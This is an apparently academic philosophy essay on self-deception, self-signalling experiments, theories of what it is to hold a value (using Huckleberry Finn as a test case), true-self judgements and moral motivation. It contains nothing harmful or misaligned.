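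The requirement also makes the classification of a case depend on a small difference in confidence. Mele suggests that readers who think of belief in degrees can treat it as confidence above 0.5. Ellen would then believe she was passing if she were 45 per cent confident that she was failing, but believe she was failing if she were 55 per cent confident. Her excuses and her dread might be the same in both cases, so it would be odd to call her deluded in one and self-deceived in the other. Funkhouser has since suggested that the dispute is partly about which cases are most typical and interesting. It therefore seems better to treat betrayal by conduct as a mark of one important kind of self-deception than to require it of every case.

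### Acting for the sake of the news

Avowal may be a means of self-deception as well as a result of it. In a 1984 experiment, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some participants that people with a life-shortening heart condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it worse. After a minute on an exercise bike, the participants repeated the test, and most changed how long they lasted in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart. Since keeping an arm in cold water cannot cure a heart condition, they were manipulating the evidence about their own health.

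Most participants denied having tried to change their result. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of these people also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that people can act from a motive without believing at any level that they are doing so. For example, a woman may enter law school to win her parents' love and believe only that she wants to be a lawyer. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec accept that motives could work this way but think Mele understates what the participants did. They argue that the participants manufactured evidence rather than just misreading it, and that for their tolerance to shift, some part of them had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they needed to last.

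Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use the term "self-signalling" for choosing an action partly for what it will tell you about yourself. They apply the idea to speech, using an incident one of them witnessed. A doctoral student with almost nothing to show for about six years' work told her friends over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry over him.

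To explain such cases, they distinguish three levels of belief. *Deep belief* drives what people do, including what they say, but people largely cannot observe it. *Stated belief* is what people say. *Experienced belief* is what people conclude about themselves after hearing themselves say it, and it determines how they feel. People attempt self-deception when they state something that does not match their deep belief, and succeed if their experienced belief comes to match the statement.

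In the basic model, the total value of an action is

*V*(*x*, θ°) = *u*(*x*, θ°) + λ Σ *v*(θ) Pr(θ | *x*),

where the sum runs over all the values that θ might have.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cold-water experiment |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A trait that matters to the person but that they cannot observe directly | Sensitivity to cold |
| θ° | The trait's actual value | How sensitive the person really is |
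| *x* | What the person does | How long they keep the arm in the water |
| *u*(*x*, θ°) | The satisfaction or discomfort of the action itself | The pain |
| *v*(θ) | How good or bad it would feel to learn that the trait has the value θ | Relief or anxiety about the heart |
| Pr(θ \| *x*) | The probability the person gives to θ after seeing what they did | What they infer from how long they lasted |
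| λ | How much weight the person gives to such news | How much they want to hear that they are healthy |

If λ is zero, people simply do what suits them. As λ rises, they give up more comfort for better news.

The student wants good news about her prospects, so the hidden trait is now her own reading of the evidence. Let θ_S be the probability that she deep down gives to an event *S*, such as finishing on time, and let *U*(*x*, *S*) be the value to her of saying *x* if *S* happens. The expected value of saying *x* is then *u*(*x*, θ) = Σ θ_S *U*(*x*, *S*), summed over the possible events, and the total value is

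*V*(*x*, θ°) = *u*(*x*, θ°) + λ Σ *u*(*x*, θ) Pr(θ | *x*).

The first part depends on what she really thinks will happen, and the second on what she will conclude she thinks once she has spoken. If the second outweighs the first, she will say something her deep belief does not support.

Her conclusion depends on how far she recognizes her own self-deception. She may take her words at face value, reasoning that she would not have said them if they weren't true, in which case they reassure her and the self-deception succeeds. Or she may know that she talks this way to feel better and discount what she says, as she would another student's boasting.

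The model predicts that she may go on making the claim even if it no longer convinces her. Saying "I will finish on schedule" gives her little comfort, but she would fully believe "I won't finish on schedule", so she has to keep saying the hopeful thing to avoid the alternative. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this with political correctness, where people keep to an official view that they may not hold. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) use the same idea to explain why some self-deceptive statements sound like rituals. It would also explain the sherry, since a student who was sure of herself could have laughed at the remark.

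### An experiment with Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton students unfamiliar with Korean writing. The students classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". They earned two cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group, but never learned which answers were right.

The students then saw the same characters in a new order. Before each character appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female. Once they saw it, they classified it again and rated their confidence. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. The three best performers would also win $40. This bonus depended on how accurately they classified for some students, and on how accurately they guessed for the others.

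A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a rather female-looking character had a reason to see it as male, because then her guess would be right. But calling it male could not make the guess more accurate, and she would probably lose money for classifying it wrongly.

Let *a* be the value to her of a correct guess and *c* the value of a correct classification, including any effect on her hopes of the bonus. Let θ°_M and θ°_F be the probabilities she deep down gives to the character's being male and female. If she treats the two categories alike, the advantage of calling it male after guessing "male" is

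*c*(θ°_M − θ°_F) + λ*a*[E(θ_M | male) − E(θ_M | female)].

She will infer that she had given "male" a probability of E(θ_M | male) if she answered "male", and E(θ_M | female) if she answered "female". She calls the character male whenever the total is positive.

Suppose the characters range evenly from certainly female to certainly male, and she takes her own answers at face value. When she answers "male", she infers that the character has, on average, a 0.75 probability of being male. When she answers "female", she infers a probability of 0.25. If λ is 0.4 and the two rewards are equal, she calls a character male whenever she deep down thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that it is. If a correct guess becomes worth three times as much as a correct classification, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

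If she recognizes her own self-deception, answering "male" reassures her less, but she may still do it every time. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec calculate that this happens once λ exceeds 2*c*/*a*. Their calculation treats the two answers symmetrically, which is inaccurate when she always gives the same one. Without that simplification, the threshold is 2*c*/(*a* − *c*), provided *a* is larger than *c*. With either threshold, a bonus for guessing should produce more false confirmations than a bonus for classifying.

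The results fit this prediction.

| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first, and matched the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Same as the first, although it contradicted the guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Changed so as to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed, although the first had matched the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |

The last row shows roughly how often people change their minds about an ambiguous shape for no particular reason. Students changed their answers to match their guesses more often than that, by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and by 14.8 points when it was for guessing.

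The 30 students with the strongest bias were the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2 per cent, but fell to 62.8 per cent in the second. Their classifications implied that about 76 per cent of their guesses were right, which they should have found hard to believe. Confirming a guess did not make them more confident, though it did have that effect on the 20 moderately biased students, whose classifications implied a more plausible success rate of 63 per cent. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that the moderately biased students believed their own answers, while the strongly biased students gave theirs without believing them.

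This is decent evidence that people will pay for good news about themselves, but weaker evidence for three levels of belief. Nobody measured whether the students knew they were biased. A student's first classification also shows only what she thought earlier. If guessing "male" made the character look male to her, she reported what she saw, and Mele could explain her answer as ordinary biased belief. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec admit they cannot rule this out, but they point out that the most biased students confirmed their guesses unusually quickly, which suggests they were ignoring the evidence, not reinterpreting it.

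Other experiments suggest that clear feedback limits self-deception. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told people that their speed at tracking a dot indicated their intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* describes people who had a chance to cheat on a test and then predicted their scores on later tests, which they took without the answers. They overestimated their scores on the second and third tests, and their predictions became realistic only on the fourth.

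### A generous woman whom nobody asks

People rarely get such clear feedback about their values, and they can arrange to get even less. Suppose Helen tells her friends that she is generous and that anyone in trouble only has to ask, but nobody does. She left the school committee a month before its annual appeal, saying the meetings were dull. She doesn't answer her cousin's calls in the last week of the month, when his rent is due. If a colleague mentions money troubles, she remembers an appointment. She has not refused a request for help in ten years, and she is proud of this.

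The self-signalling model explains why Helen avoids requests instead of turning them down. If her cousin asked for money, she would have to give it or refuse, and by refusing she would learn something about herself that she does not want to know. She learns very little from leaving a call unanswered, as long as she accepts her own explanation that she was busy, so she can keep her money and still think well of herself.

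Whether Helen is sincere when she says "I'm generous" depends on what is behind the words.

| Account | What her avowal is | Sincere by Searle's condition? | Sincere by Mellor's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A real belief that she keeps apart from the belief that she is mean | Yes | Yes, if she recognises the belief she avows |
| Audi | A sincere avowal of something she knows to be false | No | Only if she thinks she believes it |
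| Mele | An ordinary belief that she formed by misreading her own record | Yes | Yes |
| Funkhouser | An expression of her false belief that she believes she is generous | No | Yes |
| Gendler | A pretence that she is generous | No, if she does not also believe it | Yes, if she takes the pretence for belief |

Audi calls such avowals sincere although the speaker does not believe them, so he has to reject Searle's condition. If sincerity requires consciously taking the claim to be true, Helen is sincere on Davidson's and Mele's accounts, and probably on the others too if she feels no doubt as she speaks. In the self-signalling model, she is sincere if her words convince her, because she then consciously accepts them, whatever her deep belief is. If she says them only because she could not bear to say the opposite, she does not assent to them, although she is not trying to fool her friends.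 On Eriksson's stricter account, she is not sincere in any of these cases, because ten years of well-timed absences give her reason to doubt what she says.

Helen could not settle the matter by asking herself in private. Van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, imagines a man silently composing a speech to a woman who has told him that he no longer loves her. He has no other audience and nothing obvious to gain, so his thoughts should be as sincere as any expression of belief. Yet he argues like "a cheap lawyer", leaving out whatever does not suit his case. Helen's private thoughts about her generosity might be no more reliable than what she tells her friends.

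Helen wants to believe that she is generous, but she might also want to *be* generous. Funkhouser (2012), in *Practical Self-Deception*, argues that people can deceive themselves directly about values and desires, not only about beliefs. He describes a boy who loves drawing until his father teaches him that art is worthless and unmanly. The boy wants to value business instead, so he dwells on its advantages and suppresses his enthusiasm for art. He ends up calling art a waste of time, but he still doodles and paintings still move him. Funkhouser says such people often only "half-value" what they are trying to value. If Helen dwells on how good it feels to give and sometimes sends her cousin a small cheque before he can ask, she may similarly half-value generosity.

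Helen's efforts also suggest that her avowal is not completely empty, since she would not go to so much trouble if generosity meant nothing to her. MacKenzie argues in *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* that self-deception is motivated by what people value but prevents them from valuing it properly. Helen may care about being a generous person without caring much about her cousin's rent, which is what a generous person would be thinking about.

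## Can a person hold a value they reject or do not know they have?

Funkhouser's young artist wants to value business but only partly succeeds. The philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On that theory, the boy would already have succeeded, because he wants to want a career in business. Helen may also value generosity in this sense, if she wishes she wanted to help people.

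Lewis needed the second desire because a person can desire something without valuing it, as when an addict craves a drug but places no value on it. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) also asks what makes something a value, rather than just a thing that someone happens to value. His rough answer is that a value is something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so people can value things that are not values.

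Desiring to desire something still doesn't seem to be enough for valuing it. Suppose a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving for a while to understand them better. She desires to desire the drug, but she doesn't value it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used a similar example in 1971, thought that people endorse a motive only if they also want it to move them to act.

### Values that a person endorses

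Frankfurt's best-known character is an addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. His strongest desire is for the drug, yet that desire seems alien to him. On Frankfurt's early theory, people make a desire their own by stepping back from their desires, criticising them, and forming a higher-order desire about which should prevail. The addict's higher-order desire is to abstain, so the craving is not his own.

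Gary Watson divided the mind into a motivational system, which includes appetites and urges, and a valuational system, which produces judgements about what is worth doing. On a theory modelled on this division, a person's own values are the things they judge worth pursuing when they are calm and not deceiving themselves.

Both theories rule out rejected values by definition. They also have trouble with unrecognised values, because nobody can endorse a motive they have never noticed. Under them, the man who drives four hours to help his brother would not hold family loyalty as a value until he had thought about it. A defender could say that he would endorse it on reflection, but he might remain unconvinced that family loyalty is good and still make the drive the next time his brother called.

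*Self-expression* (Sripada 2015) raises a further difficulty, adapted from an example of Watson's. A man with a puritanical upbringing judges, however calmly he considers it, that the pleasures of the flesh are forbidden. Sripada thinks this judgement reflects what others taught him and not where he himself stands. If so, endorsement theories need a way to tell which of a person's judgements are really theirs. It would be circular to pick out the ones that reflect the person's values, because the theories are meant to explain what those values are.

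Reflective theories also leave out people who do little reflecting. A young child may comfort a crying parent, and a woman with some dementia may enjoy helping to cook for her family. Both seem to be acting on something that matters to them.

### Valuing something one thinks worthless

Judging that something is good is also different from valuing it. Most of us can agree that the Icelandic sagas are a great achievement without feeling any urge to read them. Watson later wrote that his early work had failed to distinguish valuing something from judging it good.

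Samuel Scheffler therefore combines judgement with emotion. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out Scheffler's four conditions for valuing something for its own sake:

1. The person believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. They are liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
3. They are disposed to experience these emotions as merited.
4. They are disposed to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action.

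Someone who values opera, for example, believes that going to the opera is worthwhile. They are thrilled by a good finale and disappointed by a cancelled performance, think both feelings are appropriate, and keep evenings free for the opera. Niko Kolodny similarly holds that valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and believing there are reasons for this vulnerability.

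Kubala thinks that people can satisfy the last three of Scheffler's conditions without the first and still value something. In Kubala's example, Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time that overpays athletes and sometimes makes fans violent. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the players, and is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. He feels no embarrassment about this. At first he doesn't notice that he has come to value football. When someone later points this out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

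One objection is that Rafael may value only the excitement of the tournament, which he could consistently think worthwhile. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps following matches after the tournament ends. If he does, he probably values football itself. Another objection is that he must believe deep down that football is good. But the only evidence for this hidden belief would be his emotions and behaviour, so those seem to be what makes it true that he values football. This is Kubala's best argument, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep Scheffler's first condition.

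It is less clear that Rafael can find his disappointment merited while sincerely denying that the match was worth caring about. Kubala answers that the cancellation of a trashy television show can seem to merit sadness even to a viewer who can't name anything good about the show. Scheffler could reply that this viewer already sees some good in it. The example also concerns something the viewer considers trivial, and Kubala sets aside things people consider bad. The father who is warmer when his child's marks are good disapproves of his own warmth and does not experience it as merited, so even on Kubala's looser account he doesn't value the marks in the way he appears to.

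### Four dispositions that make up a care

Sripada proposes that a person's own values are their cares. The idea begins with chains of motives. Katya wants to catch a bus to get to a chemistry class, which she needs for a medical degree, which she wants so that she can become a good doctor. The chain ends with something she cares about, relieving the suffering of people in need. A care consists of four dispositions:

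1. **Motivation.** The person wants to promote the thing for its own sake.
2. **Commitment.** They want to go on caring about it. If someone offered them a pill that would erase the care, they would not be indifferent.
3. **Evaluation.** They tend to judge that the thing is good, or that there are reasons to promote it.
4. **Emotion.** Their feelings follow its fortunes. They are anxious when something threatens it, glad when it does well, and sad when it suffers.

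Sripada argues that if all four are true of someone, the thing must matter to them, whether or not they approve of the attitude or know they have it. The puritanical man thinks he cares about sexual propriety, but if nothing in his mind plays this role, he is wrong. He may really care about pleasing his family and church.

The pill helps sort out the cases of rejected values. The father would presumably be glad to take one that stopped his child's marks from affecting him, and he would miss nothing, so his reaction to the marks is a habit rather than a care. Someone who decides to give up a real care, such as an old love, may have good reasons for taking the pill, but Sripada thinks some part of them will feel a loss.

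The third disposition is a problem for the idea that people can care about what they reject, because someone who always judges a thing to be bad does not seem disposed to judge it good. Sripada compares cares with poisons. A poison is still a poison if the victim takes an antidote and survives. Similarly, something such as a strict upbringing could prevent a person from making the favourable judgements that their care disposes them to make. But, as Schwitzgebel says of belief, we can't excuse every missing disposition, and a person with only some of the dispositions may be in between caring and not caring.

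| Theory | What makes a value one's own | Can it be unrecognised? | Can it be rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's early view | A higher-order desire that it should move one to act | No | No |
| Watson's early view | A cool judgement that it is worth pursuing | No | No |
| Lewis | Desiring to desire it | Only if the second desire is unrecognised too | Only if one still wants to want it |
| Scheffler | Believing it valuable, with fitting emotions and reasons | Yes, if one has not noticed the belief | No |
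| Kubala | The same, without the belief | Yes | Yes, if one thinks it trivial |
| Sripada | The four dispositions of caring | Yes | Yes |

### Huckleberry Finn's failure to do what he thinks right

Philosophers have tested these theories on an episode in chapter 16 of Twain's novel. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery in Missouri. They think they will soon reach a free state. Jim talks happily about buying his wife and children, or having someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is horrified because he thinks he has helped rob a woman who never harmed him, and now Jim plans to rob a man Huck has never met. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather".

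As Huck paddles away in a canoe, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Then two armed men looking for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white and lets them think he is Huck's father and has smallpox. Afterwards Huck feels wretched, because he believes he was too weak to do right.

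Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy, Bennett means any kind of fellow-feeling, including pity and a reluctance to cause someone harm, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour reporting Jim. Huck can say exactly why he should do it, but when he hears Jim's words across the water he only feels sick. On this reading, Huck's moral principles are those of slave-owning Missouri, and his feelings for Jim happen to override them.

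Sympathy does not always prevail over principle. Bennett's other examples are Heinrich Himmler, who in his view kept his sympathies but acted against them, and the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who seems to have felt little for the people he thought God was right to torture for ever. Bennett concludes that people should let their sympathies put pressure on their principles, as Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War turned him against the idea that it is sweet to die for one's country. But principles should sometimes prevail. For example, a mother who cannot bear to hand her screaming baby to a doctor should do it anyway.

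In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) thinks this makes Huck sound merely squeamish, like someone who is kind to animals with big eyes. If he were only squeamish, he would deserve no more praise than a grocer who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. She holds that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they recognise those reasons as moral.

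On Arpaly's reading, Huck holds such a value. During the journey he keeps noticing, without thinking it over, that Jim talks, hopes and worries much as he does. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. By the time he meets the slave hunters, he sees Jim as a person, and this is largely why he can't turn him in. Yet he doesn't believe, even unconsciously, that he is doing the right thing. Arpaly compares him with a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping classmates.

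Acting against one's own best judgement is called akrasia. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call it inverse akrasia when the action is the better one. They reject the idea that people deserve credit only for actions that come from reflective reason or higher-order desires. They argue that how much praise or blame someone deserves depends partly on how deep the beliefs and desires behind the action are, and on how little they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes. If Huck's regard for Jim is deep, he can deserve praise for acting on it despite his official opinions.

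Theories of valuing disagree about Huck, as expected, but he is not a clear case of someone who rejects the value he acts on. Arpaly notes that Huck believes in loyalty to friends but thinks property rights outweigh it here. He therefore rejects the action of helping Jim without rejecting everything that draws him to it. Watson or Scheffler could allow that Huck values his friend, since he may well think Jim worth caring about. They would find it harder to accept that he values Jim's freedom, or the equality of black and white people, which he never believes in.

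### Reading the rest of the novel

Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, asks how many of the reasons for an action a person must respond to in order to deserve praise for it. Trudy gives Annabelle a biscuit to make her happy, which is a good reason. But Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would hurt other people to please her, so Harman thinks Trudy deserves no praise. Yet if people had to respond to every consideration that makes an action right, hardly anyone would deserve praise, and Huck certainly wouldn't.

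Trudy also shows how narrow a value can be. Her conduct towards Annabelle looks like kindness, but she doesn't value kindness. Huck's concern might likewise extend only to Jim. Clarke (2020) argues for something like this in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*. In the last part of the novel, a family is holding Jim captive in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could free him easily, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when it breaks his teeth, Huck is pleased with how well it worked.

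Someone who cares about a friend should feel distress at this, if caring includes emotions that depend on how the friend fares. Huck also never questions slavery and takes little interest in any other slave. When Jim gives up his own escape to help the wounded Tom, Huck explains it by deciding that Jim is "white inside". Clarke thinks that at the time of the slave hunters, Huck had at most realised that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This explains his lie as well as Arpaly's hypothesis does, but it would not earn him praise by her standard. Huck's prejudices also shape his sympathies, which counts against Bennett. He feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children, but not for the children.

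Clarke is probably right that we cannot tell from chapter 16 alone what Huck has noticed about Jim. But the later chapters are weaker evidence than they seem. Clarke follows literary scholars who read them as an allegory of how white Americans treated freed slaves after the Civil War. If Twain wrote them for that purpose, Huck may behave as the allegory requires rather than as his character would. Shortly before, he had decided to free Jim even if it meant going to hell.

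Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck believed he was doing wrong. Twain wrote new lines for his public readings of the episode in 1895, including one in which Huck says as he paddles off that he can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Twain described the story as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton concludes that Huck is not akratic, since at the crucial moment he has no settled judgement to act against. His feeling for Jim already strikes him as moral, and his nagging conscience would have tormented him whichever choice he made.

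Twain wrote these lines a decade after publishing the novel. In the novel, Huck returns to the raft and says he knew very well that he had done wrong. Holton has to take "wrong" to mean wrong by the standards of Huck's conscience, which is possible but strained. Still, the novel shows Huck losing his certainty as he paddles, so he may be a better example of someone torn between two values than of someone who holds a value he rejects.

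Holton also thinks people rarely act for moral reasons without being aware of it. He calls this moral blindsight, after a condition in which people respond to things they apparently cannot see. One reason is that people like to think well of themselves, so if they had a good motive they would probably find it. Another is that sympathy tends to produce moral beliefs, much as seeing something tends to make us believe it is there. Taylor (2012) disputes the second reason in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, arguing that many of our everyday moral responses to people don't depend on beliefs about them. Even if Holton is right, his first reason applies only to values that flatter us, and the manager who likes deference has a strong incentive not to notice it.

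### A Huck who turns Jim in

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller imagines a boy with the same attachments as Twain's Huck who overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over, as he thinks he should. Enkrasia is acting in line with one's judgement. Rudy-Hiller calls this case inverse enkrasia because the boy does wrong by following a mistaken judgement that his deepest cares oppose.

The case is aimed at Sripada and others who think that people are responsible only for actions that express their deep self, which for Sripada means their cares. The argument is short:

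1. If people are responsible only for what expresses their cares, this Huck is not to blame.
2. His action does not express his cares, since he cares about Jim and acts on a judgement with no root in anything he cares about.
3. But he does seem to be to blame. He is a competent person who intentionally does something terrible.
4. So people can be responsible for actions that do not express their cares.

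Rudy-Hiller adds two milder cases. The puritanical man rudely rejects a gentle advance from a charming acquaintance, and a usually generous Ayn Rand enthusiast forces herself to turn down a charity's request for help. All three people seem blameworthy.

One reply is that the real Huck could never have turned Jim in. But Arpaly praises him for acting on good reasons, not for being unable to act otherwise. He has motives on both sides, so he might well have turned Jim in.

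A better reply is that the boy must care at least a little about the rules he obeys, since upbringing usually works by making children care about things. Rudy-Hiller answers with a distinction from Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) between accepting a norm and being in its grip. As Rudy-Hiller uses these terms, people accept a norm when it moves them through something they care about. They are in its grip when habit, social pressure or the situation moves them, independently of what they care about. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. In that case, she has followed them only because she was in their grip.

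Gibbard drew the distinction differently. He tied accepting a norm closely to what a person would avow in a discussion of what to do, while a person can be in the grip of a norm they would reject if asked. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people gave what they thought were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Gibbard suggests that they accepted a norm against hurting others but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. On Gibbard's version, the boy who betrays Jim accepts the norm of returning slaves, because he would defend it to anyone. Rudy-Hiller acknowledges repurposing the distinction, which changes it from a contrast between avowed and unavowed norms to one between norms a person cares about and norms they don't.

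The most serious reply is that Huck's action expresses some other care, perhaps about property rights or simply about being good. Sripada allows a person's cares to conflict, and an action can express just one of them. Rudy-Hiller objects that if expressing any care at all is enough for responsibility, the theory excuses nobody. Even a man who drives a getaway car with a gun to his head cares about staying alive. We should therefore ask only about the care that matches the judgement the person acts on. For Huck, this is a care about upholding slavery, which he lacks.

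This objection works better for the driver than for Huck. Twain's Huck worries constantly about doing right, is miserable when he thinks he has failed, and is overjoyed when he decides to tell. That looks very much like caring about being good, and it could explain the betrayal more directly than anything on Rudy-Hiller's list. Rudy-Hiller can stipulate a boy who lacks this care and is moved by his belief alone, but then it is harder to be sure what we think of him. He begins to resemble someone carrying out a drill, and he may seem less to blame.

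Rudy-Hiller concedes that nobody has tested how ordinary people judge such cases. In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker studied reactions to the Huck who helps Jim, not to one who betrays him. But Rudy-Hiller argues that several theories of blame agree that a Huck who betrays Jim is blameworthy, because he breaks a moral obligation, damages their relationship, and treats some bad considerations as sufficient reason for acting, if only once.

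### Being to blame and holding a value

Rudy-Hiller's argument is largely compatible with Sripada's account of what people value. It even relies on that account, since the case works only if the boy cares about Jim and not about slavery, whatever he says. The argument instead challenges the further claim that people are responsible only for acting on their own values. Reis-Dennis similarly argues that blame responds to what people do more than to their deep selves.

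Other critics think the link between caring and responsibility fails in the opposite direction. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that Sripada's account implies that recovering addicts are responsible for their relapses, which seems wrong. Here too, the account may be mistaken about responsibility rather than about caring. A woman who drinks again after a year sober may care about drinking, in that she misses it and would feel a loss if the attachment vanished, and still deserve understanding more than blame.

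Separating the two questions also weakens a popular argument for the caring theory. Sripada says we praise Huck because helping Jim expresses what Huck cares about. But if a single act can earn blame without expressing the agent's values, it might also earn praise without expressing them. So our admiration for Huck's lie is poor evidence that he values Jim. Better evidence is that Huck keeps Jim's secret for weeks, minds what Jim thinks of him, and believes he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in.

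The two Hucks also hold the same values when the slave hunters speak to them, though one acts on what he cares about and the other on what he thinks is right. Nobody would say that the second boy had never cared about Jim, just as nobody would say that a parent who misses a child's concert for work doesn't love the child. If the boy went home untroubled, slept well and never thought of Jim again, that would be a reason to doubt that he had cared.

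### Whose morals decide which self is the true one?

Arpaly and Schroeder observe that readers take Huck's action to show that he is really a good boy whose bad opinions are superficial. Readers may think so because of something about Huck, or because they approve of what he did. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe investigated this kind of judgement in three studies, reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014).

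In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, meaning who they really were deep inside. They were more likely to say so when the change was for the better. For example, a father seems to be discovering who he is if he goes from neglectful to devoted, but losing himself if he changes the other way.

The second study used behaviour on which liberals and conservatives disagree. Participants tended to see the true self in whichever behaviour their own values favoured. Everyone read about the same people, so if participants had only been working out what those people cared about, their own politics should have made much less difference.

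The third study compared beliefs with feelings. In one kind of case, a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In another, a man believes that there is nothing wrong with it but has negative feelings about it. In both cases, the true self lies in the belief according to an endorsement theory, and in the feeling according to a theory based on feeling. Participants still tended to assign to the true self whatever they considered good, whether it was a belief or a feeling, so their answers did not consistently fit either theory.

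This result is a problem for anyone who relies on intuitions about Huck. Almost all modern readers think slavery was evil, so they would be inclined to see Huck's feelings as the real Huck even if he cared very little about Jim. Juliet, the philosophy professor, is the reverse case, with good principles and bad reactions, and many readers will feel that the real Juliet is the one who argues for equality. Both intuitions fit the readers' own morality, but no theory that always prefers judgement, or always prefers feeling, fits both.

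The experiments concern what people say about others' true selves. They don't show that there is no fact about what someone values, but they give us a reason to check our verdicts against criteria that ignore whether a value is good, such as Sripada's four dispositions. If the manager seeks deference for its own sake, warms to people who give it, would miss it if she stopped wanting it, and keeps finding reasons to promote people who defer to her, then she cares about deference, even though many people who like her will want to say that deep down she prefers candour.

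## What behaviour shows that a stated value is held?

A recruit would learn more about what a manager values from the people she promotes than from her speeches about candour. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare similarly argues that the surest way to find out which moral principles people hold is to study what they do, because the function of a moral principle is to guide conduct.

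### Must a sincere value judgement motivate?

Hare's claim would be easier to defend if motivational internalism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as the view that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated, at least to some degree, to act on it. Externalists think people are usually motivated to act on their moral judgements but can make them without any such motivation.

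Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that people's motives tend to change when they change their minds about what is right. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades her that it is permissible, we expect her to stop going. Internalism predicts this, but an externalist can also explain it by saying that Jones wants to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing right would be a fetish. Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that a person can want to be moral and also care directly about other people. If so, the change in Jones's motivation doesn't favour either side much.

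The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, who judges that some actions are wrong but doesn't care at all. Internalists usually answer that he doesn't really make the judgement. He may be using "wrong" only in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong".

This answer is less convincing about a woman who has spent 20 years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and loses her motivation, but she still thinks that she and people like her ought to do this work. She is not depressed, and she seems to mean what she says. Some internalists reply that her judgement still counts as a moral one because it motivated her in the past. This reply saves a version of internalism, but it means that her present inaction is no longer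 a test of her sincerity.

Internalism holds that people who judge that they ought to do something have at least some motivation to do it. Weakness of will is compatible with this view. A smoker who judges that she ought to stop, but lights another cigarette, probably does want to stop and just wants the cigarette more. Depression is harder to explain, because a depressed father may judge that he ought to play with his children and feel no inclination to get out of bed. His case is a counterexample to internalism without exceptions, which Milevski (2016) calls unconditional. Many internalists therefore say that judgements must motivate people only if they are practically rational or psychologically normal. Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, this version is trivially true.

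Roskies also offers real patients as counterexamples. People with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can do well on intelligence tests and reason normally about moral questions, yet often fail to act on their conclusions. They also lack the usual skin responses to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as evidence that they have no motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the patients may not be making real moral judgements, or may have some motivation after all. The second reply seems stronger, since a missing skin response is better evidence about emotion than about motivation.

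Even if internalism is true without exception, one failure to act cannot show that a judgement was insincere, because some other motive may have been stronger. A complete lack of motivation would show insincerity, but only if internalism is true, because under externalism the amoralist may be sincere.

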